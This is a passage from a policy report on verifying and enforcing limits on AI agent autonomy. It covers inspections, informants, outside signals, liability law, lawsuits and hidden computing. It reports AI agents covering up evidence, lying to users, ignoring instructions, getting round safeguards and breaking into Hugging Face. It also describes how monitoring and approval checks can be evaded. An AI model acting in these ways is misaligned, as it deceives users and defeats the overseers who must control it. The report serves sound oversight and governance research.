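Anthropic cooperated with this study, but a company that was cheating would not. A company that knows inspectors read its messages can give sensitive instructions orally, and an engineer can keep an approval script on a private laptop. Inspectors could take a copy, or a hash, of each log entry as the company writes it, so that the company could not change it later without being caught, but this would not help if the entry was false from the start.

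The agents themselves may tamper with the records. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes an October 2026 warning that AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. Testers also spent three weeks at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses in the systems both companies use to monitor their own agents. Whole-lab inspection would rely on monitoring that companies already operate, so it would have the same weaknesses.

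Another difficulty is that these inspections depend on the companies' consent. The companies chose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially. But they still depend on it for access, and a company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR published unwelcome findings a week after its study at Anthropic ended, which is some evidence against this worry, but it comes from one company, whose chief executive was campaigning for embedded evaluators at the time.

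In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), state legislators who sponsored such laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. The framework would still be voluntary, although the sponsors did not see it as a substitute for government action. A statute like the one Amodei has outlined would require companies to admit evaluators.

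A treaty would need to specify what happens when a state refuses entry to inspectors. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation. The treaty could also define refusal as a breach of procedure, which would give other states grounds to respond without proving that the state was hiding a violation.

### Interviews and informants

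Inspectors can learn a lot by asking people about events. If they interview two reviewers separately, the reviewers should agree on who trained them, when they last rejected a change and what happened next. A false story becomes harder to maintain as the questions become more detailed. Baker and colleagues regard interviews as simple and well precedented, but note that they work only if the people involved cannot lie undetected.

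Employees are less reliable on questions of degree. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about how much they used AI and what difference it made, METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly. An inspector would learn more by asking a reviewer to open yesterday's queue and explain three decisions than by asking what share of the work AI does.

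Informants can expose a breach that nobody thought to ask about. Their value depends largely on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting the breach in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 5% if five people know, 40% if 50 know and 95% if 300 know. A secret training project in 2023 would have needed a large team of engineers. A laboratory whose agents do most of the research may need only a few people who know how little supervision the agents get, so informants become scarcer as automated AI research advances.

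These people have some legal protection, but lawmakers did not write it with autonomy limits in mind. Since January 2026 a Californian law, SB 53, has forbidden frontier AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53, to a manager or to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who noticed that the approval step was off might not work on safety, and would find it hard to argue that the missing step created a danger of catastrophe. If an autonomy limit became law, California's general employment code would help, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal statute.

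A 2019 EU directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act exempts research done before a system reaches the market, so an employee whose laboratory let agents design its next model might have no breach to report.

These laws protect people from employers, but they don't help when the state itself is cheating, because the state writes the laws and runs the prisons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear reactor, gave a British newspaper details and photographs of the country's secret weapons work. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years. The information got out, but everyone else in such a programme saw how he was punished. Baker and colleagues propose narrowly scoped, non-public reporting and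 discuss ways to shield informants from their own governments. They consider it unclear how effective such programmes would be, because a state can choose accomplices for their loyalty.

### Signs visible from outside

Sometimes other people hold evidence that a defector cannot edit. The repair company's customers have their own logs, which show when each change reached their systems. When 400 changes arrive over two hours and 13 minutes and each depends on the one before, there is no time for review, because an agent would need all that time just to make them. If the changes are independent, a team of reviewers working in parallel could keep up. The customers also have little reason to check their logs, because they are pleased with the speed.

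Staffing can raise the same suspicion. If the company finishes 100 jobs a month, reviewing each change for three minutes would take 2,000 hours, the full-time work of about 13 people. Job advertisements, professional profiles and annual accounts may suggest that it employs four. It could be using contractors who don't appear in these sources, so a regulator should treat the gap as a reason to ask for the rota.

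Layoff notices are weaker evidence. American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, and since 2025 New York has asked employers on the form whether automation played a part. Inspectors would have reason to question a company that dismissed its reviewers while its agents' output grew. But companies fill in the form themselves, they may have moved the work to a supplier, and those that never hired reviewers would have none to lay off. Leading laboratories could also automate their research while hiring more people.

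A sudden stop in publishing can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the scientists involved must be working on a bomb. Analysts could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing or change employers without saying where they went. This would work less well for companies that already publish little of their research.

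In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used a literature review and 14 interviews with specialists to identify twelve public traces that AI systems outside human control might leave. They rated each for how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal. They rated purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to obtain and moderately useful, and network traffic to the few companies that run the strongest models as harder to obtain but more useful. Activity at an inhuman pace, such as several days of uninterrupted code changes, scored low on usefulness because people can easily mimic it.

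Bollinger and colleagues observe that as agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Human approval can become nominal this way without anyone planning it. They argue that monitors should therefore watch how people respond to an agent as well as what it does. They also conclude that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that agents on an organisation's own machines leave fewer traces than agents in the cloud. Nobody has tested their framework against a confirmed case.

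### What 698 incidents can show

People already share many of their conversations with AI systems publicly. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for posts containing screenshots of these conversations or links to them. Among 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, it identified 698 incidents related to scheming, after removing duplicates. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the system's developers or users want. Each incident scored at least five out of nine for strength of evidence.

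The incidents show that agents in ordinary use sometimes ignore direct instructions, get around safeguards and lie to users. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident.

Dividing 698 by 183,420 doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour, because search terms selected the posts and nobody knows how many conversations went unshared. Many of the incidents involve disobedience without concealment, which the study counts as related to scheming but not as scheming. Screenshots can be faked, although links to the original conversations are much harder to forge. More people also gave agents longer and riskier work during those months, which could have raised the count even if the agents behaved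 the same.

The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) later put the year's total above 1,600, most of them from software developers. It also reported that the observatory considers its figures an undercount, because an incident is recorded only if someone notices it, recognises it as significant and posts it.

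For an autonomy limit, that dependence on a reader is a more basic problem than undercounting. Each incident is in the collection because someone looked at what an agent had done and objected publicly. A company whose staff supervise their agents closely and complain when something goes wrong could appear many times, while one that lets its agents run with nobody reading the output might not appear at all.

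## The case for liability and legal duties on firms

Someone whose records an AI agent has destroyed will notice without a monitoring body's help, and has a strong reason to find out who was responsible. Supporters of liability want to use that motive. They argue that if whoever removes human review must pay for the harm that follows, companies will work out for themselves which actions are too risky to leave unreviewed, so a regulator need not watch every system.

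A lawsuit also lets the victim's lawyers demand the dated history of the approval setting, read the company's messages about it and question the engineer under oath. But they get that access only after somebody has sued, and the repair company's customers have nothing to sue over until an agent breaks something.

### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose one unread change wipes a week of a hospital's patient records. In a negligence claim, the hospital has to show that the repair company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the loss. The switched-off approval step is good evidence of carelessness. The company will probably argue that an employee with three minutes to read the change would have missed the fault too. If that is true, the missing supervision did not cause the loss and the hospital's claim fails.

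An autonomy limit would help the hospital here even if no regulator enforced it. Many American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as proof, or at least evidence, of carelessness if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. The hospital would no longer have to argue about what reasonable companies do, though it would still have to prove that the breach caused the harm.

Under strict liability, which courts already apply to activities such as blasting, the hospital would only have to show that the agent's change wiped the records. The company would pay even if ten careful people had approved the change, so nobody would need to reconstruct how closely anyone had supervised the agent. Strict liability also affects how many agents a company runs, because the company has to pay for accidents that happen despite its care. Under negligence it pays nothing for these accidents, so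 it can ignore them when choosing between a hundred agents and ten thousand.

Strict liability doesn't require a company to use a human reviewer. Reviewing a job of 400 changes takes 20 hours and costs $1,200 at $60 an hour. If an unreviewed job has one chance in 10,000 of causing a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $500, so a company that expects to pay for every accident will still skip the review. An economist might call that the right decision. Someone who wants a limit because many small delegations add up to a loss of control would disagree, even if the company paid for every accident.

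Product liability falls on whoever makes or sells a defective product. The victim must prove a defect but not carelessness, and American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An agent sold without any approval step might count as defective under that test. If the repair company removed the step itself, the agent's maker will blame the alteration, and the repair company will say it sells a service, not a product.

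If the hospital signed a typical business software contract, it may recover little under any of these rules, because such contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. The cap may not limit claims by its patients, who didn't sign the contract.

### The law in California and Europe

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in defence that the AI acted autonomously. The bill that created it, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

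The section is narrower than it sounds, because a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still show a "want of ordinary care", which is the existing test in California, according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill.

Courts will probably decide cases about AI autonomy on foreseeability. Reed and colleagues point out that people aren't legally responsible for everything their human agents or machines do. Their liability depends on whether they could foresee the risk and what precautions they took, and both are harder to establish when an AI acts unpredictably. So a company that may no longer use "the AI did it" as a defence can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. That argument has become weaker since July 2026, because a developer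 that removes supervision now can hardly call an escape unimaginable.

The first prominent legal test concerns that escape. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit that the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought in September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an order against unlawful business practices. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, and relies on section 1714.46 to make the company answerable for its agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. That sequence would help prove that the breach was foreseeable. But the computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission,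 and section 1714.46 only removes a defence, so LASST must still persuade the court that OpenAI knew enough. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued. LASST says its injury was the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the breach, and it wants court orders instead of damages. This is a problem for the theory that victims will detect and pursue violations. A victim may depend on the company that harmed it for business, or may not want customers to hear more about its security.

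EU member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after that date. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume the product defective, which would hurt a company that had falsified or deleted its approval records.

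The directive protects people, not organisations, so the hospital could not claim for its records, although a patient could claim for an injury that resulted from the loss of those records. A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and developers of models that nobody fully understands will surely try this defence in member states that have not removed it.

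The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's output, which the hospital would find hardest to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault claims. Osmond and Jego add that the AI Act does not make clear who is responsible when a business takes another company's open-weight model, builds a loop around it and connects it to a live database.

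### Strict liability for the most autonomous systems

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. He objects to the negligence standard because liability under it usually depends on whether a developer skipped a known precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe, a developer could take every known precaution, still impose a large risk on everyone else, and owe nothing.

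In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, ties liability more directly to autonomy. He proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any company responsible. Systems weak in one of the three qualities could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability. A developer could therefore lower its legal risk by making a system narrower or keeping people in control of it.

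A court would still have to decide whether a system was highly autonomous, but it would be judging one incident, with logs and lawyers on both sides, which is easier than rating every system in advance. Developers would have to guess how a court would rate their systems, and cautious ones might assume a high rating. Aguirre wants hard caps on compute as well as liability.

### A $5 billion company and a $50 billion harm

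Liability deters a firm less when the damage could exceed its assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm with $5 billion in assets could gain $3 billion by secretly letting its agents work unsupervised. It estimates a 30% chance that this causes a $50 billion disaster for which a court holds it liable. If it had to pay in full, the expected cost would be $15 billion, far more than the gain. But it can lose only its $5 billion, so the expected cost is $1.5 billion, half the gain from cheating.

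The calculation assumes that the shareholders have taken out the $3 billion. If the money stays in the firm, the firm has $8 billion to lose. Its expected worth after cheating is then 70% of that, or $5.6 billion, compared with $5 billion if it behaves. Cheating is still more profitable, though by less. If the gain is paid out, honesty is the better choice only when the firm has more than $10 billion in assets or the chance of liability is above 60%. Damages therefore deter larger companies more easily, and they hardly deter a small company that has little to lose.

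Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, and Weil recommends it. An insurer that knew about the 30% chance would charge at least $15 billion for full cover, which would make cheating pointless. But this firm is cheating in secret, so the insurer may believe that employees supervise the agents and that the risk is one in 1,000. It would then charge about $50 million. After the disaster, the insurer would pay the victims and sue the firm for lying, but it could recover no more than the firm's $5 billion. The victims would be much better off than without insurance, but the firm's expected cost would be back to roughly $1.5 billion.

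Insurance deters secret cheating only if the insurer can find it, and the insurer must work from the same approval records as any other inspector. Advocates can reply that an insurer with $50 billion at stake will look harder than an underfunded regulator. A good precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, which sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Unlike a boiler, however, an AI system may operate differently once the inspector has left.

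It is also unclear who could write such a policy. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If so, a law requiring full cover would in effect ban frontier development, and a law requiring less would leave some losses uninsured.

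American nuclear law makes reactor operators share liability for accidents, up to a limit. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that, all the operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to around $16 billion. They owe nothing more unless Congress decides otherwise. A similar pool for AI would give each laboratory a financial reason to report a rival's cheating, and there are few enough laboratories that they might well hear about it.

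### Charging for near misses

Damages fail completely if nobody is left to sue or the courts have stopped working. A company that considers only its financial liability would treat human extinction as no worse than bankruptcy.

Weil replies that courts should collect the money earlier, by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million accident, and one chance in 10,000 of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $50 million a year in expected harm, for which no court could ever collect damages. To make the company bear that cost, a court would have to add $500 million to the damages for each $20 million accident.

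That addition is 25 times the actual loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would rarely be constitutional, and most states reserve such awards for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's plan would therefore need new doctrine or legislation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and another at one in 1,000, the addition would be $500 million by the first estimate and $5 billion by the second.

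Charging firms for near misses works best for agents that cause frequent small accidents in public. A laboratory that secretly lets its agents design their successors may not harm anyone outside the building until a successor exists, so there may be no earlier near miss to charge for.

### The suit to stop frontier development

Other litigants have tried to act before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). They sued under the same Unfair Competition Law that LASST used. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the deployment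 of systems that can escape their developers' control. If they won on recursive self-improvement, a judge would impose a limit on AI autonomy that no legislature had written.

The plaintiffs have to show that they lost something themselves. Like LASST, they say that they diverted resources from other work, and the California Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna that this can be enough. They will probably find it harder to show that the practices are unlawful, since no statute forbids a company from using one model to improve another. They argue that the conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers public health and interferes with other people's computers. This argument fits the break-in at Hugging Face better than research that has not yet harmed anyone. California judges may also decline such a case if it would require them to decide economic policy.

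Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Those warnings make it hard for the companies to call a disaster unforeseeable. But citing them in a lawsuit also gives executives a reason to say less in public about the risks.

No court had ruled by 13 November. An order would bind only these defendants, and the judge could punish disobedience only after learning of it, so enforcement would still depend on verification. Lawsuits can also challenge limits on AI. According to Bot Mutiny, a separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

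Florida's attorney general has a simpler route, because a state doesn't have to count diverted staff hours. In September the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, but OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. Altman has also linked a pause to the July incident, so it is hard to tell how much the filing contributed.

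### Claims against a state

All these claims usually fail against a foreign government, because national courts grant it immunity for acts of government. Governments also limit claims against themselves at home. The United States lets people sue over the carelessness of federal employees, but not over policy choices or combat. It can also promise to cover a defence contractor's losses, which removes the contractor's reason to worry about damages.

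States have accepted strict liability to one another at least once. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the convention and other rules, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. In that case everyone knew whose satellite it was, but a state whose secret AI agents break into a foreign power grid will deny that the agents belong to it.

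Advocates of liability can fairly answer that private firms, which have shareholders and money to lose, now do most frontier AI development. This argument holds as long as governments leave the work to those firms.

### Knowing which agent did it

Before anyone can collect damages, somebody has to connect the harm to a person or company. *How to Count AIs*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes thin identification, which ties each of an AI's actions to a human, from thick identification, which tells one AI agent from another. Thick identification is harder because agents can copy themselves, split, merge and run on several models at once.

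Thin identification could work much like a number plate. A registrar gives each company a secret digital key, the company's agents sign their requests with it, and the receiving server records the signature. After an attack, the victim asks the registrar whose key produced the signature. In the repair company's case, this would prove which firm made the change that wiped the records, but not whether a person had read the change.

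The article proposes an "A-corp", a legal entity owned by people and run by AI agents that can hold property, sue and be sued. Since the agents would need the entity's resources, those with shared goals should gather in the same one and respond to the threat of losing those resources. That might make agents easier to hold to account, but it would also give them more independence, which autonomy limits are meant to restrict. It could also worsen the $5 billion problem if owners could put their riskiest agents into entities with almost no money.

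A defector would sign its agents' requests only if it could not do business otherwise. If banks and cloud providers refused unsigned requests, the repair company would have to sign its requests, because it wants its agents to work openly in customers' systems. But a group that wants to break into those systems would instead steal someone else's key. According to the LASST complaint, the OpenAI agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials.

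### Agents that refuse to break the rule

A law could require AI agents to refuse illegal actions, instead of punishing their owners afterwards. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi extend this idea to states. A government's agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. For example, the treaty could restrict cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research". A state that deployed these agents would commit itself in advance to complying, and its rivals might then accept less intrusive monitoring. Maas and Olasunkanmi also want international law to attribute the agents' actions to the state that deploys them, so that the state could not disown those actions.

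The idea of AI agents that refuse orders to violate a treaty is still a research proposal with unsolved technical and legal problems, and it leaves aside agents that private companies run. The safeguard would also have to withstand an owner who tries to remove it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A state that controls its own models could do the same to a treaty-following agent after inspectors had approved it, or keep a second model without the safeguard for the work it wanted to hide.

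The device is more promising where the defector doesn't control the model. If the repair company rents its model from a large laboratory, the laboratory can train the model to refuse any live change that lacks a valid approval, and the repair company cannot retrain it without the laboratory's help. But the company can still write a script that supplies the approvals. The model receives an employee's name and a time, and cannot tell that the employee is on holiday.

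## How much hidden computing a defector would need

The repair company rents its model, so the laboratory that supplies it could cut it off. A defector who wants to avoid that needs an open-weight model and chips that no inspector knows about. Sceptics of autonomy limits think a small number of chips would be enough, while supporters of hardware controls think any serious cheat would need a building that satellites can find. Both can be right, because they have different cheats in mind. A criminal group may want a few unsupervised agents to break into networks, and a business may want to run without employees who approve anything. A state may want its agents to design better and better models until it overtakes its rivals, which takes far more computing than either of those.

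### How many agents a chip can run

The number of agents that can work at the same time depends on how quickly the chips produce text:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose a defector has 1,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, and each agent uses 50 tokens a second. Together the chips produce a million tokens a second, enough to run 20,000 agents, and the site draws a megawatt or two. Each agent writes about 4.3 million tokens a day, 27 times what a person could read working full-time.

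The least certain input is how much one chip produces. Wccftech and StorageReview, two technology news sites, and Nvidia itself have published results for Nvidia's GB300 chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Dividing each result by the number of chips gives these figures:

| Test | Source | Tokens per second per chip | Agents on 1,000 chips, at 50 tokens a second each |
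|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, very long inputs | Wccftech | 226 | 4,500 |
| GB300, standard industry test, requests arriving as from live users | StorageReview | 5,400 | 108,000 |
| GB300, standard industry test, highest total output | Nvidia | 9,400 | 188,000 |
| Vera Rubin, standard industry test | Nvidia | 16,400 | 329,000 |

The counts above 100,000 are probably too high. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that a chip reaches its highest total output by handling many requests together, which slows the answer to each one. A chip that produces 9,400 tokens a second in total may therefore not be able to give each agent 50 tokens a second. The test with long inputs is closer to real agent work, because an agent rereads a growing record of what it has done. On the other hand, the formula ignores that chips can serve other agents while one agent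 waits for its tools to run. For 1,000 current chips, anything from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of agents seems plausible.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site has may still badly misjudge how many agents it can run. Most proposals count H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same number of calculations per second. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 system counts as about two and a half H100s. But SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 chip produced up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 75 tokens a second. Counting H100-equivalents could therefore understate the number of agents by a factor of about 20.

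Power is no steadier as a measure, because output per megawatt depends on the chip. Nvidia replayed recorded coding sessions by AI agents and found that a megawatt of Vera Rubin chips produced up to 30 times the output of a megawatt of GB300s. This is Nvidia's own best-case figure, and SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed it.

### A few agents, or a company without staff

A defector's chips must together hold a full copy of a model before they can run even one agent, so the formula underestimates how many chips a very small defector needs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each and require six chips with 288 gigabytes apiece. Those six chips could run about 120 agents at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, or 27 at the rate in the long-input test.

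The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the price of a state-of-the-art AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A well-funded criminal group could buy one, and a poorer group could rent one. Either could download an open-weight model for free. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the best models by around eight months.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would let people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. The original draft would also have allowed six undeclared GB300 chips, because they do about as many calculations per second as 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced that the draft would also count memory, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. That would catch a full copy of V4 Pro, but a smaller or more compressed model would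 still fit.

A company without staff needs more chips, though not many more. In the earlier example, the company's models write 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second. That takes 116 chips at 1,000 tokens a second each, or about 510 at the long-input rate. The company has little reason to hide these chips, because it can rent them openly from a cloud provider and look like any other customer.

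### Chips that nobody can account for

Only a few companies make AI chips, which gives inspectors their best chance of stopping a defector from acquiring thousands of them. American export controls, which ban the sale of the most advanced US AI chips to China, have already tested this idea. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The range is wide because the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling.

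The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cites a report of a single $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, which is a high estimate for an H100, those servers could run 48,000 agents.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).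 If so, a manufacturer can follow the current rules and still lose large numbers of chips, which is discouraging for chip tracking. Lawmakers have also complained that Chinese companies can use restricted chips remotely, without any smuggling.

A treaty would not necessarily fail in the same way as export controls. The Chinese government has no reason to help enforce American export controls, and the buyers of smuggled chips may use them openly at home. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to the rules and admitted inspectors. But the missing chips would already be in the country when the treaty began, and an estimate of how many there are doesn't help inspectors find them.

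In *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China search for existing chips together. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, because most chips are in giant data centres and customer records would lead to the others. If that share held for the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI has counted, about 300,000 would be missed.

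Koopmanschap and Barten derive a looser figure from the same count. They exclude the chips that analysts have traced or probably could trace, which leaves roughly a million. This is an upper limit on the size of a hidden site, since one defector would have to collect nearly all the remaining chips to reach it.

### What a hidden site looks like from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten also worked out what an outsider could see at sites of four sizes. The table below adds the number of agents, using the rates from the first example, and the time each site would need for 10²⁶ calculations. The revoked American executive order required developers to report training runs of that size.

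| H100-equivalents | Power | Agents | Time for 10²⁶ calculations | Signs, if the owner hides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 2,000 | 32 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 20,000 | 3 years | Chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 200,000 | 4 months | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
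| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 2 million | 12 days | A large industrial site |

Larger sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers or very large chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Clymer, a researcher, trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, and the 10,000-chip figure is based on this study alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

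Electricity records are less useful, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have counted draw power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. Inspectors could still visit every labelled data centre above 10 megawatts, because there are probably between 335 and 1,325 in the world. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

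Epoch AI uses satellite images, land-use maps and permits to find large sites. 404 Media reports that this search may miss sites under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. The buildings Epoch AI has found hold only 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it was looking only for the biggest.

These figures describe owners who aren't hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to look for violations, including infrared imaging, customs data and financial records. For each method that doesn't need the suspected state's permission, they also give at least one way to evade it. Like Harack and colleagues, they would therefore combine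 several methods.

The people involved in a secret site may be harder to conceal than its heat. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, as assumed earlier, the chance of exposure reaches 50% after about 17 months if 50 people know, and after 12 weeks if 300 do. A state with loyal staff would have longer. But someone also has to build the site, supply its power and replace its broken parts, and many of those people would know at least that it was secret.

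### Scattering the chips

A defector could try to avoid a conspicuous building by spreading chips over many small ones and training a model across the internet. Scher and Thiergart gave this as a reason to track chips as well as look for data centres, since several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

MIRI has since simulated such a network. Its researcher concluded that training a frontier-scale model this way would need tens of thousands of sites, each set up and maintained by technicians, and that the operation would very probably be discovered. The new memory limit would force a defector to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to an untried scale, and better training methods could weaken the conclusion.

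The conclusion also applies only to training. Inspectors who find one site in a training network may be able to trace the others through the updates that the sites exchange. Sites that only run agents can work separately, so finding one would reveal little about the rest, and each could have a few staff who don't know about the other sites. Spreading computing across many sites therefore helps a defector who wants to run many agents much more than one who wants to train a new model.

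### Longer reasoning instead of more training

A defector can also make a model more capable without further training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses much more inference. The smaller run would fall below the EU's threshold, which doesn't count the extra inference.

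Ansari's figures are an illustration, not a measurement. If they are roughly right, a training cap would let through models that can do what the cap was meant to prevent, but the defector would need more chips to run them. If an agent has to write 100 times as much text to finish a task, 1,000 chips that could support 20,000 ordinary agents would do the work of only 200. That may be acceptable to someone who needs one very good answer, such as an unknown flaw in a widely used program, but someone who wants a large workforce would need many more chips.

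### Overtaking rivals with automated research

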